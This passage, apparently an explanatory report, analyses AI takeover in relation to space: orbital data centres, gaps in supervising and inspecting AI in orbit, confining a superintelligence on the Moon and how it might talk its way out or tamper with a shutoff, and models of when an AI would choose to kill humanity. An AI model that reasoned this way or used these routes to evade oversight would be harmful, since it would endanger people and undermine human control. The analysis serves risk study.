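Defenders might also struggle to find the factory. If it used one gigawatt of power, it would give off about as much heat as a sunlit rock 3 km wide in the asteroid belt, which has many rocks of that size. Even if telescopes found the factory, a hostile operation in its early stages could look like an honest mining company.

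A decisive contest could therefore happen on Earth, over the Sun's energy, or later among the stars. The contest among the stars probably matters least, because whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving. But a contest on Earth might decide the outcome before either of the others began. An AI that had already taken over the planet would not need to build up its strength in the asteroid belt, and its move into space would be a result of its victory.

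A leader might also try to stop everyone else from launching. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers a first mover that uses debris in low orbit to make launches prohibitively difficult for others. But a discussion under *could space debris block access to outer space* concludes, after some investigation, that deliberate debris is "much less of a big deal" than it first seemed, and that there could be better ways to block launches.

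### What an AI could do with satellites alone

Today's space industry is nowhere near any of this. About 15,800 working satellites were in orbit in May 2026, and they relied on Earth for every replacement. If a superintelligence took control of several hundred of them, or even a few thousand, without robots, factories or helpers on the ground, it could cause a lot of trouble but probably couldn't hold on to power.

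Disruption would be the easiest part. Aircraft, mobile phone networks and stock exchanges use satellite signals for navigation or precise time. However, a complete failure of GPS would cost the United States only about $1 billion a day, while the COVID-19 pandemic cost it almost $10 billion a day. Many of these systems also have backups. Some atomic clocks on the ground can keep accurate enough time without GPS for about three days, and better ones for about eight months. American aviation still has hundreds of ground beacons. But the backups are patchy, and nobody knows how many smaller parts of the banking system have them.

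The AI might also be able to coerce some people. By combining images and radio data from many satellites, it could learn things that officials or companies wanted to hide, and threaten to reveal them. But the best commercial images show details only down to about 30 cm across, and even 500 observation satellites would pass over a typical place near the equator only about every six hours. Satellites carry less than 5% of the world's communications, so the AI could cut off ships, remote islands and parts of Africa much more easily than Europe or the United States.

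Lasting control is much less likely. Once the AI acted openly, operators could work out which satellites it controlled and disconnect the ground stations that served them. Governments could repair equipment, switch to cables and destroy satellites, and the AI would have no way to launch more.

This reasoning is reassuring about an AI that has only satellites, but it doesn't show that satellites would be harmless in a larger takeover. An AI that also had power on Earth could use them to see where people were and what they were doing, which could make its other methods more effective.

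### Orbital data centres are easy to see and destroy

Satellites follow predictable paths that other countries can track. Forethought concludes that orbital data centres would be "unusually easy to observe and destroy", though much harder to steal from than data centres on Earth. A thief couldn't walk in and copy the AI's software onto a memory stick, or bribe a technician to do it.

If people feared the AI itself, its vulnerability in orbit would be an advantage to them. A government that could not get soldiers into a defended data centre on Earth might still be able to disable one in orbit, but disabling a whole constellation would be much harder. Forethought estimates that destroying one satellite would cost tens of millions of dollars, while replacing it would cost a few million. At $20 million each, destroying a million satellites would cost $20 trillion. Each satellite destroyed in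 a collision would also scatter debris that could hit everyone else's satellites.

People would probably do better to cut off the supply of rockets and close the ground stations, which would work best while the constellation depended on Earth. Even then, the AI could keep running for years on the chips it already had. A ban on launches would need the rocket owners' cooperation. Forethought notes that SpaceX, the company most likely to offer cheap launches, has also run a leading AI laboratory since it bought xAI. If that laboratory lost control of its AI, the same company would own the AI, the satellites and most of the means of replacing them.

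### Would moving data centres off Earth help?

Some people hope that moving data centres, mines and factories into space would separate AIs from the one planet where people can live. It might also give AIs an alternative to fighting, because an AI that didn't mind waiting a thousand years might choose to build slowly in space rather than risk a war for Earth.

Moving an AI off Earth would reduce competition for land and the heat problem, but it would do little to stop the AI from influencing people. A radio signal takes about 2 milliseconds to reach a satellite 550 km overhead, compared with about 28 milliseconds by cable from London to New York. An AI in orbit could run a company, advise a government or operate robots in a factory almost as easily as one in the next town. Its owners would want it to, because they would have put it there to serve customers on Earth.

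Moving also wouldn't remove AI development from Earth, at least at first. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and Forethought finds that current links between satellites are far too slow for that. Developers would probably keep training new AIs on the ground and then send them to orbit, so people would be near each new AI when they knew least about it.

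Supervision might get worse in orbit. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), which proposes a way to verify decisions made by AIs on small satellites, warns that an orbital data centre could operate on its own for 86 minutes of each orbit. A satellite at 550 km circles Earth in about 95 minutes, so its operators could reach it less than a tenth of the time. Relay satellites could restore most of the lost contact. The paper also points out that taking a data centre offline for maintenance is much harder in orbit than on Earth. None of the orbital computing projects the paper reviews has a system for checking an AI's decisions as it makes them.

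Inspectors would have a similar problem. An international agreement to limit AI might depend on counting chips and checking how they were used. Inspectors can open a cabinet to examine chips on Earth, but they couldn't easily do that in orbit. Forethought suggests building satellites with no docking ports or outside data connections, which would keep out both thieves and inspectors. It would be better to inspect each satellite before launch, when inspectors could count its chips and install tamper-resistant monitoring. Inspections before launch would no longer be enough once factories in space began making chips.

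The law might also be less clear in space. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a country keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers, but companies might register theirs in a country with weak rules. Forethought suggests that AI developers might exploit these uncertainties.

### Could people isolate an AI on the Moon?

In *Preventing Existential Threat from Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a blogger called alby13 proposed a stricter plan, which was to imprison a superintelligence on the Moon, power it with a small nuclear reactor and monitor it from Earth.

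In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, the astronomers Hippke and Learned (2018) had already considered an extreme version, in which a message from aliens contains an AI and a government runs it on a computer in a box on the Moon that could be destroyed from Earth. They doubt that this would be safe, because people would have to talk to the AI to learn anything from it, and it might eventually persuade someone to release it.

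They add that if there is any chance of escape in each period, the AI will get out sooner or later. This is true if the chance stays the same. At a constant 1% a year, the AI would have about a 63% chance of escaping within a century, but only about 5% if people ended the experiment after five years. If people instead improved the prison so that the yearly chance halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. Hippke and Learned think the risk from a real alien message is very small and recommend reading it anyway, because the benefits could be very large.

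People could limit what got out of the prison by using a slow radio link. Suppose the AI's software takes up one terabyte and the link carries 1,000 bits a second. A page of text would take about 24 seconds to send, but a complete copy of the AI would take about 250 years. The slow link would make the AI much harder to copy, but the AI could still send a persuasive page of text.

A computer in a Nevada mine could have the same slow link, and inspectors could reach it in a few hours. The Moon would add protection mainly because the AI would have no other networks, workers or shops selling spare parts nearby. If people never sent it robots or manufacturing equipment, the outpost would gradually break down.

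People could also design the reactor to shut off unless it received a fresh signal from Earth every hour. A broken radio link would then stop the AI instead of leaving it out of human control. But the people sending the signal would need to know that no person or machine had altered the shutoff mechanism. Cameras could help, as long as the AI did not control the computers that ran them. Otherwise someone would have to fly there to check.

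The plan works best for a weak AI that does a narrow job, such as proving theorems, for a short time. Each additional use would require a faster link, more equipment or more freedom, so the plan works worst for an AI that people want to use for everything.

### Testing dangerous AI at separate outposts

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) suggests using outposts or other planets as test beds for advanced AI. Researchers could study each stage of development under controlled conditions without immediately putting all of humanity at risk. If an outpost lost control of its AI, people elsewhere could learn from the mistake.

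This plan has the same problem with radio, because researchers need to receive the results. A failed test would also leave a hostile AI with a base. It might be easy to cut off supplies to a small outpost on the Moon, but a test on a settled planet would give the AI an entire industry and people it could threaten. The researchers there would face most of the immediate danger.

People have to leave more decisions to an AI the farther away it is, so close supervision would be especially difficult on Mars. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of AI for space missions, notes that the radio delay forces machines there to deal with emergencies without waiting for approval. When Mars is farthest from Earth, a command responding to an event there would arrive about 44 minutes after the event. Operators could shorten the delay by living on Mars, but then they would be as isolated as the AI.

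A test in isolation might also mislead, because an AI that behaved well on the Moon, where it had little to gain by misbehaving, could behave differently when it controlled a bank or an army. Developers in a race would be tempted to skip the test, since a laboratory that could launch to Mars only every 26 months would fall far behind one that tested on Earth. Garrett's plan would need an agreement that applied to everyone, and countries able to enforce one could also require slower and more careful tests on Earth.

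### Settlements as refuges for people

Garrett also proposes that people spread out across several worlds. A disaster on one of them might then not kill everyone, and the survivors could prepare for the next attempt. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, adds that long journeys act as quarantines and that delays limit the spread of dangerous information. But it notes that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to leave one world alone.

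A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *r* be the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone on one world but can't spread. Let *j* be the yearly chance that an AI kills everyone on Earth, and *f* the chance that it then kills the people in a self-sufficient settlement too. The approximate yearly risk of extinction is

*r* + *j* with Earth alone, and *r*<sup>2</sup> + *j* × *f* with the settlement.

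Suppose *r* is 0.01% and *j* is 0.5%, figures chosen for illustration. Earth alone then has a yearly risk of 0.51%. A settlement reduces this to 0.45% if *f* is 90%, and to 0.1% if *f* is 20%. In both cases it almost removes the risk from ordinary disasters, so its value against AI depends on *f*. But *f* also has to include the risk in all later years. If people survived the takeover but the AI then had a 1% chance each year of destroying them, they would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

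#### People probably wouldn't get there in time

Garrett accepts that superintelligence might arrive within a few decades, while a self-sufficient civilisation on several planets could take many decades or even centuries. He therefore also calls for strict regulation of AI, though he doubts that countries will manage it.

A settlement helps in the long term only if it can survive without Earth. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022), which proposes storing humanity's knowledge on the Moon, says that the records could help rebuild civilisation only if the settlers had enough energy, manufacturing and spacecraft. One commenter at Practical Ethics noted that even Antarctica, which has air and is much easier to reach, still has no self-sufficient colony.

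Technology that lets people leave sooner may also help AIs leave. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* responds to Garrett by recommending self-replicating machines, which could greatly speed up industry in space. But an AI would need the same machines to live without Earth. Metzger argues that the industry would need only simple automation, like that in today's factories, and so would not be a threat. Simple automation would be less likely to act against people on its own, but a more capable AI could still take it over.

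Refuges on Earth would be cheaper and quicker to build than settlements off Earth. Practical Ethics suggests building them, though it adds that people debate how well they would work. A commenter argued that Earth would still be more hospitable than Mars after any likely disaster. The reply was that learning to build sealed, self-sufficient habitats for Mars could also improve refuges on Earth. An AI could look for people in either a refuge or a settlement, however, so both would be vulnerable.

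#### Does the empty sky support Garrett?

Garrett also suggests that AI may explain why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. If civilisations typically destroy themselves with AI within 100 to 200 years of becoming able to send radio signals, there might be only one or two in our galaxy at any time. Garrett gets this estimate by multiplying those 100 to 200 years by 0.01 new civilisations a year, a rate Garrett calls optimistic.

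*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* objects that if hostile AIs kept replacing their makers, we should expect to see those AIs spreading through space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that a capable AI industry would probably send out at least some quiet probes, though we might not notice them.

This objection doesn't apply to Garrett's idea if the AI dies along with its makers, for example in a nuclear war started by AI-controlled weapons, which Garrett does consider. A settlement would also help most in that case, because the danger would stay on one planet and no superintelligence would be left to chase the survivors. The empty sky therefore gives little support to fears of an AI that conquers one world after another, the case where a settlement would help least.

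#### Could an AI that took Earth reach Mars?

An AI that had defeated billions of people on Earth could probably defeat a few thousand on Mars. The settlers would depend on machines for air, heat and water, and would have no countryside to flee to if those machines failed. Distance within the solar system would give them time, but perhaps not much. A spacecraft launched in 2006 reached Pluto in nine and a half years, and an advanced AI could probably make the trip faster.

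The settlers' main hope might be that the AI wouldn't bother to conquer them. Governments today leave the people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, almost completely alone, though they could easily conquer the island. An AI might treat a poor, isolated settlement the same way. But an AI that wanted every available resource would eventually have a use for the settlement's land and minerals, just as it would for Earth's.

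Some settlements might deliberately cut themselves off. People might move to a distant world for religious or political reasons, or to protect humanity from this danger. Software can take over only computers that receive it, so a settlement that refused all outside signals would avoid attacks by transmitted software. The ban wouldn't stop a spacecraft, however, and the settlement might need its own superintelligence to enforce it, which would bring back the original danger.

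Having many settlements would help if their fates were independent. If each of ten settlements had a 20% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 89%. But if there were also a 50% chance that the AI could and would destroy them all, that figure would drop to about 45%. Even a hundred settlements could raise it only to 50%, because adding settlements wouldn't reduce the chance that the AI destroyed them all. The same limit applies to an AI's own backup sites.

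Some people on Earth might also survive by giving up advanced technology, since they could live by farming and would pose little threat to an AI. Settlers on Mars couldn't do that, because they would die without their machines.

Space settlers could even be in more danger than people on Earth. If an AI took over Earth and stayed there, people on Mars might outlive everyone else. But if it moved its industry to the asteroids and left Earth alone, as Tipler and Schmidhuber expect, the settlers would be the people nearest to it and would compete with it for the same materials.

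## How relocation changes the risk of human extinction

An AI's move off Earth could make human extinction more or less likely, even if the chance of an AI takeover stayed the same. Some people expect an AI to leave Earth intact because it would need the power stations, factories and workers here. An AI with a self-sufficient base on the Moon would not need them, so it would lose that reason for restraint. But it would also have less to fear from people, and so less reason to attack them.

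### An AI that would die with its makers

AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts it needs. Its chips would last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on companies around the world, whose engineers learn much of their work on the job rather than from manuals.

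An AI could learn these skills first, but it would have to test them. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI practising chipmaking more easily than they would notice that it had hostile goals. An AI that killed everyone without testing its skills would risk its whole future on them.

A commenter replied that the post overstates the difficulties because it leaves out possible ways around them. For example, the AI wouldn't have to make chips straight away. If everyone died, most of the world's computers would be available to it. At the 9% yearly loss rate used earlier for orbital data centres, it would take nearly fifty years for 99% of them to fail. An AI that needed only the last 1% would have that long to learn chipmaking, provided its robots could keep the power on.

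The AI also might not need many people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. He thinks sustaining an AI civilisation this way would take tens of millions of people. Cotra suggests thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Even 50 million people would be about 0.6% of humanity.

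An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep some of them alive, but not necessarily to spare everyone or treat anyone well. The post *The AI apocalypse myth* calls the relationship between AIs and people symbiotic, but a commenter pointed out that people also depend on animals and keep vast numbers of them as livestock.

### When the AI no longer needs people

In January 2026 Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AIs might be able to sustain and multiply themselves without people within five years, and that this was more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. They disagree mostly about how soon robots will be cheap, durable and skilled enough.

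Cotra points out that AIs would need to reach this stage before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves. They could take over sooner, because they could control the world while people still did the physical work.

An AI would probably become self-sufficient on Earth before it did so in space, since it could practise here. It would then no longer need people, but it would still need parts of the planet, such as its chip plants, which a nuclear war would destroy along with the cities. Once it had self-sufficient bases on the Moon and Mars, it could survive losing everything on Earth.

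### RAND's report on how hard it is to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examines whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarised it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American.

They considered three kinds of disaster:

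- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Pandemics.** The researchers could not rule out extinction, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000. Isolated communities would be especially hard to reach.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. Much more potent gases could make Earth uninhabitable, but the AI would have to run a huge industrial project without anyone stopping it.

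Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the human population. To cause extinction, an attack would therefore have to miss fewer than about one person in a million.

RAND also identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. It would need to operate without maintainers because it would have to find the survivors after society had collapsed. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND expects that the infrastructure AI relies on today "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

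A self-sufficient base off Earth would meet the last requirement, though the AI would also need some way to act on Earth, such as spacecraft or robots here. The base wouldn't give the AI a reason to kill anyone.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. Including soldiers and civilians killed elsewhere in the fighting, the total was still well under 0.1%. An AI that had taken over could then kill the remaining people by any method, over any length of time.

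RAND's findings are therefore more reassuring about a sudden attack than about what might happen after a takeover. The report also has little on accidental extinction. It concludes that none of its three scenarios would plausibly cause extinction unless someone intended it. But if an AI's industry on Earth kept growing, its waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable even if no one intended it. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page by AISafety.info, makes this point about people in remote places. An AI might never bother to attack them, but they would still be exposed to the side effects of its industry.

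### Less to fear from people

A secure base off Earth could also make an AI less likely to attack. An AI whose computers are all on Earth may attack people to prevent them from shutting it down. If it could keep running elsewhere, it would have less to lose by leaving them alone.

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to try to kill everyone. Let *V* be the value it places on its own future, *h* the chance that people would destroy everything it has on Earth if it didn't attack, and *s* the chance that it would survive somewhere else. Let *g* be what it would gain by taking Earth, *f* the cost of fighting, including the risk of defeat, and *d* what it would lose if there were no people to maintain its machines. An AI with no other reason to spare people would attack if

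*g* + *h* × (1 − *s*) × *V* > *f* + *d*

The table uses made-up values, with *V* at 100, *h* at 20% and *g* at 1.

| Situation | *s* | Gain from attacking | *f* | *d* | Would it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs people to maintain it | 0 | 21 | 10 | 60 | No |
| Self-sufficient, but only on Earth | 0 | 21 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Has a self-sufficient base that people can't reach | 90% | 3 | 10 | 0 | No |
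| Has a far larger industry in space than people have on Earth | 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

In this example, the AI is dangerous when it no longer needs people but they can still destroy it. It becomes less dangerous once it has a secure base. It becomes dangerous again when it is so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by taking Earth, although even a weak reason to spare people could then be enough to stop it from doing so.

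*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the hopeful part of this reasoning. It argues that powerful groups often avoid their rivals because fighting gets harder as the other side adapts and retaliates. People could try to wipe out jellyfish, for example, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. A more capable AI would find both fighting and avoidance easier, so we can't tell from its capability alone which it would choose.

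A base in space makes avoidance, in particular, easier for an AI, but the AI can't fully avoid people who might build a rival superintelligence. The essay also accepts that an AI could destroy people through indifference, much as people have harmed many rainforest species.

### The danger while the base is being built

People might attack the AI's base before it was finished, because they might never get another chance. Suppose they have a 60% chance of winning a war now but would have only a 5% chance in ten years, and that a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over. On average, people would end up with 48% of the total by fighting now and 4% by fighting later. The AI could offer them half in exchange for peace, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

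Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* traces preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks to the same basic mechanism. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that such problems are especially likely between people and AIs, partly because AIs could gain power quickly. He adds that the two sides could misjudge each other, since people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or understand how it works.

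A distant base could make both problems worse. People might mistake a harmless outpost for a factory that could soon outgrow Earth's industry, or the reverse. If the AI expected people to attack the base, it might attack them first. It might also hide the base, which would make people more suspicious if they found it.

Whether relocation makes extinction more likely therefore depends on what would have happened without it. Relocation raises the risk most if the AI would otherwise have kept needing people, or if it wants Earth's rock and energy as well as what it finds in space. It lowers the risk most if the AI could already survive without people and would have killed them mainly out of fear, provided it can finish its base in space without a war and people pose little threat to it afterwards.

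### A probability tree

The risk of extinction after an AI takeover can be divided into four steps:

1. AI takes over, with probability *t*.
2. It becomes self-sufficient off Earth, with probability *s*. From here on, *s* means this and not the chance of surviving an attack.
3. It takes over the parts of Earth that people need to live. The probability is *u*<sub>1</sub> if it is self-sufficient off Earth and *u*<sub>0</sub> if it isn't.
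4. Nobody survives. The probability is *d*<sub>1</sub> if the AI is self-sufficient off Earth and *d*<sub>0</sub> if it isn't.

For simplicity, suppose some people always survive if the AI leaves those parts of Earth alone. The chance of a takeover followed by extinction is then

*t* × [*s* × *u*<sub>1</sub> × *d*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *s*) × *u*<sub>0</sub> × *d*<sub>0</sub>]

The table shows how relocation changes the risk of extinction in two imaginary cases. In the first, the AI spares people mainly because it needs them. In the second, it has robots to do their work, and it is dangerous mainly because all its industry is on Earth and it fears being shut down. All the numbers are illustrative.

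| | AI needs people | AI fears people |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover (*t*) | 20% | 20% |
| Takes what people need, if not self-sufficient off Earth (*u*<sub>0</sub>) | 30% | 80% |
| Nobody then survives (*d*<sub>0</sub>) | 10% | 50% |
| Takes what people need, if self-sufficient off Earth (*u*<sub>1</sub>) | 60% | 20% |
| Nobody then survives (*d*<sub>1</sub>) | 60% | 50% |
| **Extinction risk if *s* is 10%** | **1.3%** | **7.4%** |
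| **Extinction risk if *s* is 80%** | **5.9%** | **3.2%** |

Making relocation much more likely raises the risk of extinction more than fourfold in the first case and cuts it by more than half in the second. The risk of a takeover is 20% throughout. In the second case, the people saved from extinction would still live under an AI's control.

Relocation increases the risk whenever *u*<sub>1</sub> × *d*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *u*<sub>0</sub> × *d*<sub>0</sub>. No one has good evidence for any of these four numbers, so any claim that relocation would clearly save or doom humanity relies on a guess about them.

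Relocation could also raise *t*, because an AI might use a base in space to build up strength for a takeover. If this raised *t* above about 46% in the second case, the extinction risk would be higher than when relocation was unlikely.

The tree also leaves out extinction without a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki include a separate term in their calculation for permanent losses without a sudden catastrophe, such as people gradually giving up control. They stress that evidence for one step of a disaster isn't evidence for the next. A working factory on the Moon would be strong evidence about *s*, but little evidence about whether the AI would use Earth or whether anyone would survive.

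### Published estimates of takeover and extinction

People often compare estimates of "AI risk" that measure different things. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt separates the chance of extinction from the expected death toll. He estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about half of all people would die on average. That average covers futures in which everyone dies, many people die, or only a few do.

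The 25% has three parts. He attributes about 15 percentage points to industrial expansion and 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. He also sees about a 5% chance that the takeover itself would kill everyone, for example because killing people made it more likely to succeed.

Relocation could reduce the risk of extinction from an AI's industry if most of the factories went to space, or increase it if the AI no longer minded ruining Earth. It could also make a violent takeover less likely if the AI felt safe enough to wait. It would do little to stop an AI that wanted people dead.

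| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Extinction, if misaligned AIs take over | About 25% |
| Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* | Billions of deaths, if AI takes over | About 50% |
| Forecasts cited by Scientific American | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Often 0 to 10% |
| Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020) | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | About 10% |

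The first two figures assume that a takeover has happened, while the last two account for the chance that none happens. If the chance of a takeover were 20%, Greenblatt's 25% would imply a 5% overall chance of a takeover followed by extinction.

More people inside AI companies now talk openly about extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that researchers at Anthropic had publicly acknowledged some chance of it within a decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, gave a personal estimate of more than 10%. If all of that risk came from takeovers, and a takeover had the 25% chance of causing extinction that Greenblatt estimates, the chance of a takeover within the decade would have to be above 40%. But some of the risk could come from people using AI as a weapon,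 which Axios lists as a separate danger.

Greenblatt counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of a takeover, but even a small yearly risk that the AI would destroy a reserve would keep adding up after that. An estimate that people would survive a takeover may therefore be a poor guide to how long they would last.

Better evidence might narrow some of these disagreements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly in their predictions and their beliefs about causes, not in their values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. The arguments about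 relocation also depend partly on testable predictions about what robots will be able to do.

### Would living in a reserve be an existential catastrophe?

Suppose everyone survives a takeover and lives comfortably on Earth, but the AI never lets them leave or regain control. This could still be an existential catastrophe under the best-known definitions.

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers any event that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a dystopia people can never escape. Both definitions depend on how much humanity could have achieved.

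Measured by the number of future lives, a reserve on Earth would lose almost all of humanity's potential. If 10 billion people at a time lived for 80 years each, and Earth stayed habitable for another billion years, about 10<sup>17</sup> people would live in the reserve. That is roughly a million times as many as have ever lived. But by Bostrom's lower estimate, delaying space settlement by only about three and a half hours would lose the same number of potential lives.

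These comparisons also show why it is hard to judge a future by how much of humanity's potential it preserves. If an AI gave humanity a galaxy, people would have perhaps 100 billion stars, but only one of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord says are within reach. Many people would consider that a magnificent future, even though humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential.

It also matters whose potential counts. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, which could include AIs. If the machines that left had rich and valuable lives, someone could argue that most of that potential had survived. Moravec would probably have agreed. Ord's definition refers to humanity, so anyone using it would first have to decide whether such machines could count as humanity's descendants.

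Even if a reserve is an existential catastrophe, it could be far better than extinction. The people in it would have friendships, children, art and ordinary pleasures, and these would still be worth having even if other galaxies were out of reach. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. On that view, a peaceful reserve might avoid most of what makes extinction bad, though its people would still have lost the freedom to decide their future.

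Survival also leaves some chance of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. After 10,000 years in a reserve, people might still persuade the AI to let them leave. Even a 1% chance of eventually settling everything within reach would be worth as much on average as 200 million galaxies. So even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term potential has a reason to prefer a reserve to extinction.

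Greenblatt thinks that whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people shouldn't greatly affect what we do now, because people would lose control either way. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, but the death toll matters much more in deciding whether to seek an agreement that would protect people if prevention failed, because the difference between the two figures is more than 5 billion lives.
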